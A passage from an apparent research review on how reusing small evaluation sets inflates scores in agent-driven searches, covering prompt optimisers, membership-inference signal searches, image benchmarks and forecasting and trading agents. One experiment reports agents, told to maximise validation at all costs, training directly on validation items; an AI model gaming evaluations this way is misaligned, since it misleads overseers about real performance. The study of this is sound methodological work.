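| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | TREC | 38.8 → 19.2 | 15.9 → 18.9 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | Banking77 | 18.8 → 1.2 | 2.9 → 1.2 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | GSM8K | 6.2 → −0.9 | 1.0 → −0.4 |
| GEPA, strong instruction | TREC | 25.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong instruction | Banking77 | 25.0 → 4.1 | 3.7 → 1.9 |
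| MIPROv2, one-sentence instruction | TREC | 11.2 → 5.8 | 12.1 → 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence instruction | Banking77 | 5.0 → −1.6 | 2.5 → 0.1 |

The 38.8-point gain was too high because the final instruction's validation score was 14.1 points too high and the starting instruction's was about 5.5 points too low. The same problem affects attack papers that report a gain over a baseline, since a baseline score that is low by chance inflates the gain.

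GEPA's true gains were no larger with 256 validation items than with 16. Scoring a candidate on 16 items takes much less compute, so GEPA could try many more candidates within the same budget. In a longer comparison, it collected 91 candidates with 16 items and only 9 with 256. This trade-off is milder for an attack search, because scoring a signal on stored outputs takes little compute. MIPROv2 had nearly the same list of instructions with either validation size, and on TREC the larger validation set doubled its true gain.

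The optimisers use these scores to choose a winner, and the paper that introduced GEPA reports accuracy on separate test sets. Validation gains can also carry over to test data. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports an optimiser run that gained 6.0 points on its validation set and 4.36 points on the test set. The validation gain was larger than 95% of the gains simulated from selection noise alone. In another case, the score rose on the validation set but fell by 0.8 points on the test set.

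Luck can come from the model's sampled outputs as well as from the choice of items. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA and a similar optimiser on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks where the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The search scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when they re-ran the selected versions eight times on the same tasks, the gains shrank to between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

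They also argue that the optimisers propose useful changes but fail to identify them. Part of their evidence is itself subject to the winner's curse. The best of 100 candidates succeeded 8.3 points more often than the average one, but with 160 runs per candidate, the best of 100 equally good candidates could lead by as much as 10 points by chance. A better comparison subtracts the lead that equally good candidates would show, which leaves an advantage of about 3.3 points from picking the best candidate for each task.

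### Stricter acceptance rules

A natural response is to demand more evidence before replacing the incumbent. Hu and Tang tested three such rules in whole runs.

- **A significance test.** McNemar's test looks only at items where one instruction is right and the other is wrong. At the 5% level, the new instruction needs at least five such items in its favour and none against.
- **A Bayes rule.** This rule estimates each rewrite's true gain from its measured gain, the noise, and the typical gains in pilot runs, and accepts the best rewrite if its estimate is positive. If all the errors were individual, with variance $e^2$, the measured gain would have to exceed $-\mu e^2/s^2$. With the numbers in the earlier example, that is 7 points.
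- **Select-then-confirm.** The loop picks the best rewrite on one half of the search set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

None of the other acceptance rules beat greedy acceptance. With 16 search items, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance on unseen items, averaged over all four settings (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower. The significance test almost never accepted anything, so it missed 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points with the 7B model.

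The Bayes rule had looked better in a test of single decisions on fresh items. In that test, the average greedy decision with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes rule did 0.77 points better than the greedy rule. One possible explanation is that in a whole run, the incumbent's lucky score already blocks many bad rewrites, so a stricter rule prevents less harm but still rejects some real improvements. Hu and Tang find this plausible but did not isolate the cause.

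The stricter rules also didn't make the final search score reliable. With 16 items, the score was still inflated by 10 to 22 points under the Bayes rule and by 10 to 18 points under select-then-confirm.

### PACE

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that a loop can stop at any moment and that treats each comparison between a candidate and the incumbent as a betting game. The loop starts with a wealth of 1. For each item on which the two differ, it multiplies its wealth by 1.5 if only the candidate is right and by 0.5 if only the incumbent is right. It accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20.

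If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 1/20. This holds no matter when the loop stops, so the loop can accept a clearly better candidate early and save evaluations. The fastest acceptance takes eight wins in a row, since $1.5^7$ is only 17.1.

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 search items. When no real improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run on maths problems, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help in a separate check. PACE made almost no changes. When Shawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, PACE accepted only that one. At 3 billion parameters, its average accuracy gain was 0.74, compared with 0.54 for greedy acceptance, but with five seeds that difference is within the noise. The planted improvement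 was also much larger than most that a real search would find.

The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, as Shawn acknowledges. If 100 worthless candidates each have up to a 5% chance of being accepted, up to five will be accepted on average. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Tests like this assume that the candidate is independent of the items used to test it. In a loop that reuses its items, earlier results on those items have shaped the candidate, so even the 5% guarantee for a single candidate no longer follows.

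In practice the damage may be small. Sun and colleagues ran 200-round searches for better classifiers, with a simpler fixed-sample test at the same 5% level standing in for PACE. Over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation items, the test accepted roughly 190 changes, of which 4 were not real improvements. When the loop instead accepted the best-scoring candidate, 75 of about 390 accepted changes were not real improvements. But this was a weak test of the objection, because the model writing the candidates got its scores from a separate development set. Accepting some useless changes also did not ruin the search, since the simple rule ended with a slightly larger true improvement, 7.04 points against 6.45.

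Their method, REUSE, restores the guarantee by telling the model only which candidates were accepted and dividing the 5% among all possible histories of acceptances. That would be very strict for an attack search. If the agent proposed one signal at a time and had already made three improvements, its 50th signal would have to beat the best so far by about 6.5 standard errors. On 250 members and 250 non-members, with errors correlated at 0.8, that is a gain of more than 0.10 in AUC. The Emory agents also see far more than a list of acceptances.

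### A small audit set

An audit set is a small held-out set used to score only the starting and final instructions. Hu and Tang compared this with two alternatives that need no new items. One uses the search score without adjustment, and the other shrinks each accepted gain by the ratio $h$, which one can estimate from the log. Each cell gives the average bias in the estimated gain, then the root-mean-square error, both in points.

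| Estimate of the gain | 16 search items | 64 search items | 256 search items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search score | 10.8 / 15.5 | 6.1 / 9.0 | 1.8 / 4.7 |
| Search score, shrunk | 0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| 64 audit items | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| 128 audit items | −0.1 / 4.4 | −0.1 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

The 64 audit items removed the bias and required 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item search used. The typical error was still about 6 points, though, and the true gain in the 16-item searches averaged only 6.2 points. An audit of this size can show that a claimed 25-point gain is wrong, but it can't distinguish a 3-point gain from none.

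Shrinkage removed most of the bias on average, but not on individual tasks. In the 16-item greedy runs, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across models and tasks. Shrinkage can correct only the errors specific to each rewrite, but the luck that builds up in a reused search set affects all the rewrites in a round together.

Despite its bias, the search score from 256 items was closer to the truth than the estimate from 64 audit items, so a very small held-out set can give a less accurate estimate than a large search set. But nobody can tell from the search score alone how biased it is. The shortlist method SIREN also needs unused items, because it corrects only for the choice within a frozen shortlist.

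Many studies of self-improving systems still don't report results on tasks that played no part in selection. Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and found that 60% reported such results. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the share was 45%.

### What an attack-signal search would have to log

Estimating the shrinkage ratio for an attack search requires the value each signal gave to each search item. DeLong's formula uses these values to calculate the error of each AUC. Subtracting the variance of these errors from the variance of the measured AUCs gives an estimate of $s^2$.

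Suppose the signals in one round have an average AUC of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.025, and the best one scores 0.62 on 250 members and 250 non-members. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, $h$ is 0.47 and the winner's estimated AUC is 0.593. If the correlation is 0.8, $h$ is 0.79 and the estimate is 0.609. The published scores alone can't show which estimate is right.

Emory AutoMIA's database stores each signal's overall scores, but Tran and colleagues don't list per-item values among its contents. Storing those for 100 signals and 500 items would add only 50,000 numbers. Anyone with the code, the stored model outputs, the list of items in each half and the random seeds could also recompute the values.

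The log should also record which signals the agent proposed together and what it had read before writing each one. The model assumes that the candidates in a round come from one distribution. NUS AutoMIA's rounds fit that assumption fairly well, but Emory's search mixes new ideas with variants of earlier signals, so one would have to analyse the two kinds separately.

Per-item values still can't be used to measure the luck that the whole search has accumulated. To measure that, a researcher can score every signal on the held-out half after the search has ended. This needs no new queries if the outputs are already stored, and it would show how inflated each signal's search score is and whether the inflation grows from parent to child. The researcher should still report the signal that won the search.

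Emory's text signals also depend on 100 sampled continuations of each text. A second batch of continuations for the same texts would show how much of a signal's score came from sampling luck, as the repeated runs did on Terminal-Bench.

Chen and colleagues recommend a null control, in which the whole loop runs on feedback that carries no information. For an attack search, this means shuffling the membership labels and having the agent search again from the beginning. The control includes the inflation from adapting to earlier scores, which shuffling the labels for a finished list of signals would miss. If the real search scores higher than all 19 shuffled searches, the result is significant at the 5% level. At Emory's limit of two hours per search, the shuffled searches would take up to 38 more hours of computing but require no new queries to the target model.

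The audit set would have to be larger than Hu and Tang's. With 32 members and 32 non-members, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is 0.073. A gain of 0.05 over a baseline would be two standard errors above zero with about 110 items of each class if the two signals' errors have a correlation of 0.8, or about 270 of each if the correlation is 0.5.

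## Research agents whose reused test scores held up

Reusing a test set sometimes inflates scores less than it did in the prompt-rewriting loops. Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same test sets for about ten years, and competitors on the website Kaggle submitted up to 35,000 entries per contest, yet later checks found little inflation. In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues reported the same for research agents. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from test sets with thousands of items, while most attack searches have a few hundred.

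### Ten years of ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, repeating the original steps as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

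Such a drop can have three causes: classifiers adapted to the old test images, new images that are harder, and sampling error. Sampling error is at most about one point with 10,000 images. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older classifiers with newer ones, whose designers had more old test scores to learn from. If adaptation were the cause, the newer classifiers should have lost more, but they lost less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to

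$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2,$$

so each point gained on the old test set was worth 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.69. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet had little chance to adapt, because its designers developed it on an earlier version of the dataset, as Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. Harder images are therefore the likelier cause, and Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new ones.

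### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it splits each test set, usually at random, into a public part that competitors get scores from and a private part that decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, 40 of which used AUC.

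In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and either average was about equally likely to be higher. An average over all submissions can hide inflation among the few best, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the differences within this top group were about one point at most.

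One of the four had $k = 24{,}532$ submissions and $n = 59{,}657$ public items. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 0.24 points, so a difference of one point is probably real overfitting. But one point is tiny compared with the worst case for an adaptive search, which is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, or 64 points here. The AUC competitions looked similar, although Roelofs and colleagues lacked the per-item scores needed to calculate error bars.

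Five of the accuracy competitions had much larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't random. The others had little test data: one had recordings from only seven people, one had 90 public items, one had 209 private items, and one had 100 private items. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as outliers and suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items. That is reasonable for a study of typical competitions, but these outliers most resemble membership benchmarks. Their larger gaps don't prove that small test sets were overfitted, because an accuracy measured on 100 items can easily be off by five points, and in some of these competitions the gap shrank among the very best submissions.

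### Similar models make similar errors

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, proposed that similarity between models is one reason for the lack of overfitting. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that pairs of classifiers were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the classifiers had the same accuracies but made errors independently, the figure would be 62%.

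High agreement between classifiers reduces the winner's curse because it means their errors are correlated. At the classifiers' average error rate of 24.4%, agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of 0.59. For a fixed list of classifiers, that correlation multiplies the expected excess of the best score by $\sqrt{1-0.59}$, or 0.64. Mania and colleagues also measured agreement of 97.5% in an automated search for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The correlation there was again about 0.6, because those classifiers were 96.8% accurate and would have agreed on 93.8% of images by chance.

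Similarity therefore removes only about a third of the excess, and test set size matters much more. Mania and colleagues calculate that, ignoring similarity, one could test 257,397 classifiers from a fixed list on ImageNet's 50,000 images and have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true value. Accounting for pairwise similarity raises that number about fourfold. With 250 members and 250 non-members, the AUC of a single worthless signal differs from its true value of 0.5 by more than 0.01 about 70% of the time.

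In an adaptive search, the protection also depends on every model the search could have reached, since a different draw of test items would have led it to different models. Each of those models must resemble one of a fairly small set. A chain of small changes can break this condition even if each model is very similar to the one before. Mania and colleagues leave open whether models for other kinds of classification are as similar to each other.

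### Strategies that fit into a few hundred bits

Another explanation is that successful strategies are short. A researcher may look at thousands of test scores, but the final strategy is often a short combination of familiar parts, which can encode little about particular test items.

Bertran and colleagues state the bound as follows. Let $\mathcal M$ be a finite set of descriptions, fixed before anyone sees the validation items, and let each description determine one model. If the loss on each of the $n$ items is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model's measured loss differs from its true loss by at most

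$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For one fixed model, the measured loss differs from the true loss by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and the proof applies Bonferroni's correction to this probability across all the descriptions. For descriptions of $b$ bits, $\ln|\mathcal M|=b\ln2$. The model can come from any adaptive search, as long as it matches one of the descriptions.

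Deciding what counts as a description is difficult. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who knows everything in the field up to the test set's creation, and nothing after it. The description must be long enough for this expert to reproduce the result. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough because momentum predates ImageNet. Batch normalisation came later and may owe its popularity to ImageNet scores, so the description must include its formula, which takes about 100 bits. For English, they count either one bit per character or ten bits per word, using a controlled vocabulary of 875 words for the per-word count.

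By these rules, describing the classifier ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits. Its measured error was 4.49%, counting an answer as right if the true class is among its top five guesses. A version of the bound adapted to low error rates puts the true error below 7.39% for the shortest description and 9.49% for the longest. These limits are useful only because the test set has 50,000 images.

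### An agent that gets 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with agents, which suit this test better than human researchers because a fresh agent remembers nothing of an earlier search. An agent called the explorer modifies training code, trains models and sees each one's validation score, for up to several hundred iterations. A second agent reads the record and compresses the strategy behind each new best model into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, gets only this prompt, the training data and some starter code, and never sees a validation score.

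The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying images in two benchmarks (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), and training an image generator, a reward model and a small language model. The validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 items, except for the language model's, which had five million tokens. Each task also had an equally large holdout set that was not used in the search.

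The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close to each other on all eight tasks. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers matched the explorer for 38 of 41 best-so-far models, and the three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The language-model strategy had about 30 non-default choices, yet its performance held up with a 16-token prompt and collapsed only at eight tokens.

"Matched" is a loose standard, though, because the reproducer's score could be up to 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. On film reviews, reproducers with an empty prompt reached 91.1%, and an explorer in a related run finished at 94.3%, so an empty prompt would roughly pass. The same is true of the census task. The gene-expression result is more convincing because an empty prompt reached 61.8% on that task, while the explorer's final accuracy was about 75%.

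On all eight tasks, the explorer's holdout scores were as good or slightly better when it received only yes-or-no feedback on each model instead of full scores. On the five classification tasks, the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points. The agents evidently didn't need exact scores, probably because the useful changes had large effects.

The test set's size, 5,000 items, would have been enough to keep the inflation small. At 94% accuracy, the standard error is 0.34 points, so the best of 300 equally good models with independent errors would score about one point too high. An AUC computed on 250 members and 250 non-members has a standard error nearly eight times as large.

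### When the agents did overfit

To check that their test could fail, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise the validation score at all costs and gave them the validation items with their labels. Agents trained directly on these items. For 38 of the 102 best-so-far models, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer in each of these 38 cases and in 6 of the other 64.

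This experiment included the only small validation sets in the study: 200 items for CIFAR-10, 500 for ImageNet and 1,000 for gene expression. But agents in these runs could also read the labels, so the results can't show how much an agent would overfit a small set from scores alone, which is the case that matters for an attack search.

The reproduction test would also be much weaker for attack signals. Training a new model from a short recipe removes most of the luck in the original model's score, but a signal is a short formula with no training step, so reproducing it also reproduces its lucky score on the search set.

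Even a signal with a very short description can score well by luck when the search set is small. If a search takes a fixed list of 30 worthless signals, flips each one to whichever direction scores better on the search set, and averages them, the result takes only 30 bits to describe, one for each choice of direction. Its expected AUC on the search set is 0.61 with 250 members and 250 non-members, and 0.525 with 5,000 of each.

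### The bound for an attack signal

The bound needs a small change for AUC, which averages over pairs of one member and one non-member. Matching each member with a different non-member gives 250 independent pairs, and the AUC is the average over all such matchings. The same bound then holds by Hoeffding's inequality, with $n$ equal to the size of the smaller class. The table shows how far a measured score could be from the true score, at 95% confidence.

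| Description | Accuracy, 50,000 items | Accuracy, 5,000 items | AUC, 250 + 250 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance (0 bits) | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Picked from a fixed list of 100 (6.6 bits) | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.129 |
| 100 bits | 0.027 | 0.085 | 0.382 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.083 | 0.264 | 1.181 |

For the last entry, $1{,}000\ln2=693$, and $\ln(2/0.05)$ adds 3.7, so the bound is $\sqrt{697/500}=1.18$, which is useless because an AUC can't be wrong by more than 1. Picking from a fixed list of 100 takes only $\log_2 100=6.6$ bits, because the description only has to give the signal's place in the list.

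Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but long descriptions need high scores even under a sharper calculation. With the normal approximation, a 1,000-bit description would have to score 0.96, which is 37 standard errors above 0.5. Lowering the bound in the table to 0.05 would require about 140,000 members and as many non-members.

A real signal can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. Emory AutoMIA's best ArXiv signal fits into 23 words: "Edit distance in words, capped at 10, over longer length. One minus median to ending, times one minus median between continuations, square root." That is 144 bits at one bit per character, or 230 at ten bits per word. On 250 items of each class, the bounds are 0.46 and 0.57, which are still too wide to show that a search score of 0.73 is better than guessing. That would require a description of at most 33 bits, or about three words. (The signal's published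 AUC of 0.730 comes from the held-out half, so it doesn't need this correction.)

### What a language model already expects

Counting every possible text equally is wasteful, since most strings of words describe nothing. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) uses a language model to assign each prompt a probability $p(m)$ instead. If each description may fail with probability $\delta\,p(m)$, the total is still at most $\delta$, and the bound for description $m$ becomes

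$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln p(m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

An expected description therefore incurs only a small penalty. Bertran and colleagues suggest this refinement for their own prompts but note that nobody has yet built a suitable prior for prompts written by agents.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried it with a few hundred examples or fewer. Their task was detecting hate speech, and they compared the probability of a prompt on its own with its probability after two sentences about the task. The context reduced the cost of "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 57 bits to 39. Their best result came from searching for the prompt with the lowest bound, which produced "Is this hate speech?" at 25 bits. With 160 examples, the bound on its error rate was 0.47, and its error on test data was 0.11. (The published bound omits a factor of two that appears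 in their formula and would raise it to 0.61, but solving the underlying inequality exactly gives 0.37.)

An attack signal described in 25 bits would have a bound of 0.21 with 250 items of each class. If context shortened the 144-bit signal by a third, as it did the handwritten prompt, the bound would still be 0.38. A language model's predictions lower the bound, but not by enough for a signal with several unusual parts.

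One could also directly measure how expected a winning signal is. After the search, a fresh agent that has seen no scores would write 1,000 signals for the same task. If the winner is among them, it belongs to a list that doesn't depend on the search items, and identifying it within that list takes about 10 bits. By the normal approximation, its search AUC would then need to exceed only 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. The match must be exact, because a variant with a different cut-off could have a different score.

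All of this requires a language model whose predictions don't depend on the search items. Arora and Zhang's expert knows nothing from after the test set was made, but a current model may have been trained on papers that report which signals work on MIMIR or WikiMIA. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with public benchmarks. Newly collected items would avoid it.

### From 50,000 images to 500 texts

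Image benchmarks had larger test sets, and the real differences between classifiers were also large. AlexNet and the best classifier in Recht and colleagues' study were 26 points apart on the original ImageNet test, or more than 100 standard errors. Chance has little effect on a ranking when the differences are that large, but attack signals probably differ much less in performance.

Image classifiers also learn from a separate training set, and their designers use the test scores only to choose among them. An attack agent gets all its feedback about what works from the search set. Mania and colleagues cite work suggesting that ImageNet's 1,000 classes may make its test set harder to overfit, while membership inference has only two, member and non-member.

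The results from smaller sets are consistent with this. Inflation in the prompt-rewriting loops was large with 16 items and much smaller with 256, and NUS AutoMIA's top five signals lost an average of 0.063 on unused data. Restricting the feedback doesn't always prevent overfitting, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that even the Ladder can overfit severely when the sample is small.

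An experiment with a large pool of texts whose membership was randomly assigned, such as the Pile's official training and test data, could settle whether the lesson from large benchmarks carries over. It would run the same attack agent on search sets with 250, 1,000 and 5,000 items of each class, using 25 fresh draws for each size, and score every signal on several thousand unseen items. Averaging over the draws would measure the winner's inflation at the smallest size to within about 0.005.

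If the inflation at 250 items were below 0.01, attack searches would be as robust as the image benchmarks, and small search sets would be less of a worry. If it were 0.05 at 250 items and 0.01 at 5,000, sample size would be the main reason the large benchmarks held up. The same data would allow Recht and colleagues' comparison of gains. In a plot of each signal's AUC on unseen items against its search AUC, the slope would be near 1 if the gains are real and near 0 if they are mostly luck.

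## Forecasting and trading agents tested on later data

Economists and traders often hold out the most recent years of data instead of a random half. Two studies from August 2026 did this for agent searches that logged every attempt. In one, two of three forecasting rules kept part of their advantage on the later data, and the third lost all of it. In the other, none of the agents' trading strategies passed, but a strategy deliberately given the next day's returns passed every statistical test.

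### Three searches for a better forecast

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) asked agents to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro area economic growth into one. The simple average is hard to beat, because estimating a weight for each forecaster adds errors. peLASSO, a 2019 method, drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality, but someone has to choose its two settings. The 2019 study had reported the settings that worked best in hindsight. The agents had to find a rule for choosing the settings from past data alone.

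Each search used four files. A written contract described the task. The agent could edit one script, which turned past data into a forecast. A locked evaluator ran the script at each forecast date, gave it only the data from earlier dates, and returned the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of its errors. A log recorded every attempt as kept, discarded or crashed. The agent kept a change if the error fell and otherwise undid it.

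Shin ran three searches with Claude Code, each starting from the simple average. Each was allowed about 200 experiments, and they ran 232, 228 and 201. The searches were scored on 65 quarterly forecasts between late 2000 and the end of 2016. Shin assembled the holdout, the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the searches had ended. The table gives each rule's error divided by the simple average's error, so lower is better.

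| Rule | Search sample | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters (2019 study) | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

Run 1's gain over the simple average shrank from 14.2% to 5.5%, and Run 2's shrank from 49.0% to 18.9%, so each kept about 39% of its original gain. Run 3 went from 19.2% better than the simple average to 8.9% worse.

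With only 36 quarters, these results are uncertain. The one-sided p-values for the gains on the holdout are 0.18 for Run 1 and 0.13 for Run 2. The published errors imply that the four quarters of 2020 account for 87% of the simple average's squared error, so the holdout column mostly measures how each rule performed during the pandemic. Without 2020, Run 1 keeps nearly all of its gain and Run 2 keeps about half.

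Run 3's failure is uncertain too. Shin rebuilt the dataset from current sources, which changed the growth figures for the search years by 0.08 percentage points on average. Run 3's relative error on the holdout then fell from 1.089 to 0.962, although Run 3 still did worse than the simple average when 2020 was excluded.

### Forty-six improvements that didn't last

The agents kept 42, 61 and 46 scripts in the three runs. If the scripts had been independent draws from the same distribution, about six would have set a new record in a search of this length. The agents were clearly building on earlier scripts, but in Run 3 dozens of successive improvements still produced a rule that did worse on later data.

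Shin also scored two simpler versions of each rule on the holdout, which helps show where the losses come from. Each cell gives the relative error on the search sample, then on the holdout.

| Search | Simplest version | Intermediate version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.964 → 1.027 | 0.924 → 1.004 | 0.858 → 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 0.898 → 0.980 | 0.869 → 0.990 | 0.510 → 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 0.870 → 1.005 | 0.869 → 1.020 | 0.808 → 1.089 |

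In Run 1, the relative error fell by 0.106 between the simplest and final versions on the search sample and by 0.082 on the holdout, so most of the search's improvement held up on later data. From the search sample to the holdout, the relative error rose by 0.087 for the final version and by 0.063 for the simplest. The simplest version came from the search's first phase and had been through less selection, so a change in the economy or in the forecasters may explain much of its rise.

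Run 3 looks more like overfitting. Its last phase blended in a second forecasting method, which lowered the error on the search sample but raised it on the holdout.

### Deflating a Sharpe ratio

Gencay (2026) applied a stricter set of tests to trading strategies in *What survives honest evaluation?*. The usual score for a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, so with five years of data it is about 0.45, which is large compared with most strategies' true Sharpe ratios.

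The agent could build strategies only from approved tools, none of which used future prices. The system tested each valid strategy on a design period, 2017 to 2021, and recorded the test in a ledger. The search used no data from the held-out period, 2022 to 2025.

The ledger supplies the number of trials for the Deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed to correct for selection and for returns that aren't normally distributed. It begins with the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

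$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1{Ne}\Big)\right].$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios in the ledger and $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, 0.577. The bracket approximates the expected maximum of $N$ standard normals. The Deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how many standard errors the winner's Sharpe ratio, $S$, is above this threshold:

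$$\mathrm{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{S-SR_0}{\mathrm{SE}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{T-1}\Big(1-aS+\frac{(b-1)S^2}{4}\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of returns, $a$ their skewness and $b$ their kurtosis, and both Sharpe ratios are per return instead of per year.

In Gencay's main search, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, and the ledger reached 102 trials. The best strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding all the stocks. The Sharpe ratios in the ledger had a standard deviation of about 0.48, which puts the threshold at $0.48\times2.54$, or about 1.21. The winner was 0.48 above it. Over five years that is $0.48\times\sqrt5=1.07$ standard errors, which gives a Deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, short of the required 0.95. (This doesn't mean that the strategy has an 86% chance of being real. It is closer to one minus a p-value.)

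The same calculation works for AUCs, with 0.5 added to the threshold. For the best of 100 worthless signals on 250 members and 250 non-members, a deflated score of 0.95 requires an AUC of 0.608 if the signals' errors are independent and 0.572 if their correlation is 0.8. The exact 5% thresholds for a fixed list were 0.585 and 0.568, so deflation is stricter than necessary, mainly when the errors are independent. It adjusts for correlation automatically, because errors that all the signals share don't increase the spread of their scores. But it counts only the signals in the log, so it can be too lenient for an adaptive search.

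### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposed a different check based on ranks. It divides the data into an even number of blocks, picks the best strategy on half the blocks, and finds that strategy's rank on the other half. It repeats this for every way of choosing half the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks at or below the median on the other half.

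Suppose there are two strategies and four quarters, and the strategy with the higher total return wins.

| Strategy | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Y | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

There are six ways to choose two quarters. In the three that include quarter 1, X wins with 6% against Y's 2%, then loses on the other two quarters with 0% against 2%. In the remaining three, Y wins with 2% against 0%, then loses with 2% against 6%. The winner always loses on the other half, so the probability of overfitting is 100%, even though X has the higher total. If X had earned 2% in every quarter, the probability would be zero.

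For attack signals, the blocks would be random groups of members and non-members, and the winner would be the signal with the highest AUC. However, Bailey and colleagues write that when a search uses earlier results to choose what to try next, only its final result should be included in the comparison. By that rule, Emory AutoMIA's hundred signals from one search would count as one candidate, so the check would need many searches.

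A low probability also doesn't mean the winner's score is accurate. In Gencay's main search the probability was 0.01, yet the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 on the held-out years. Most of the other strategies lost money, so the winner could easily stay above the median.

### No discovered strategy was certified

Gencay certifies a strategy if the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio on the held-out period excludes zero. For the winner of the main search, the interval ran from −0.80 to 1.14. A second search, with Claude Sonnet 5, found a strategy whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33. In a separate test on 39 exchange-traded funds, with nine held-out years, the Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23. The probability of backtest overfitting had been 0.80, which was a useful warning in that case.

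The tests can certify a strategy, since over the same nine years they certified both a fund that tracks the US stock market (Sharpe ratio 0.85) and an equally weighted portfolio of all 39 funds (0.71).

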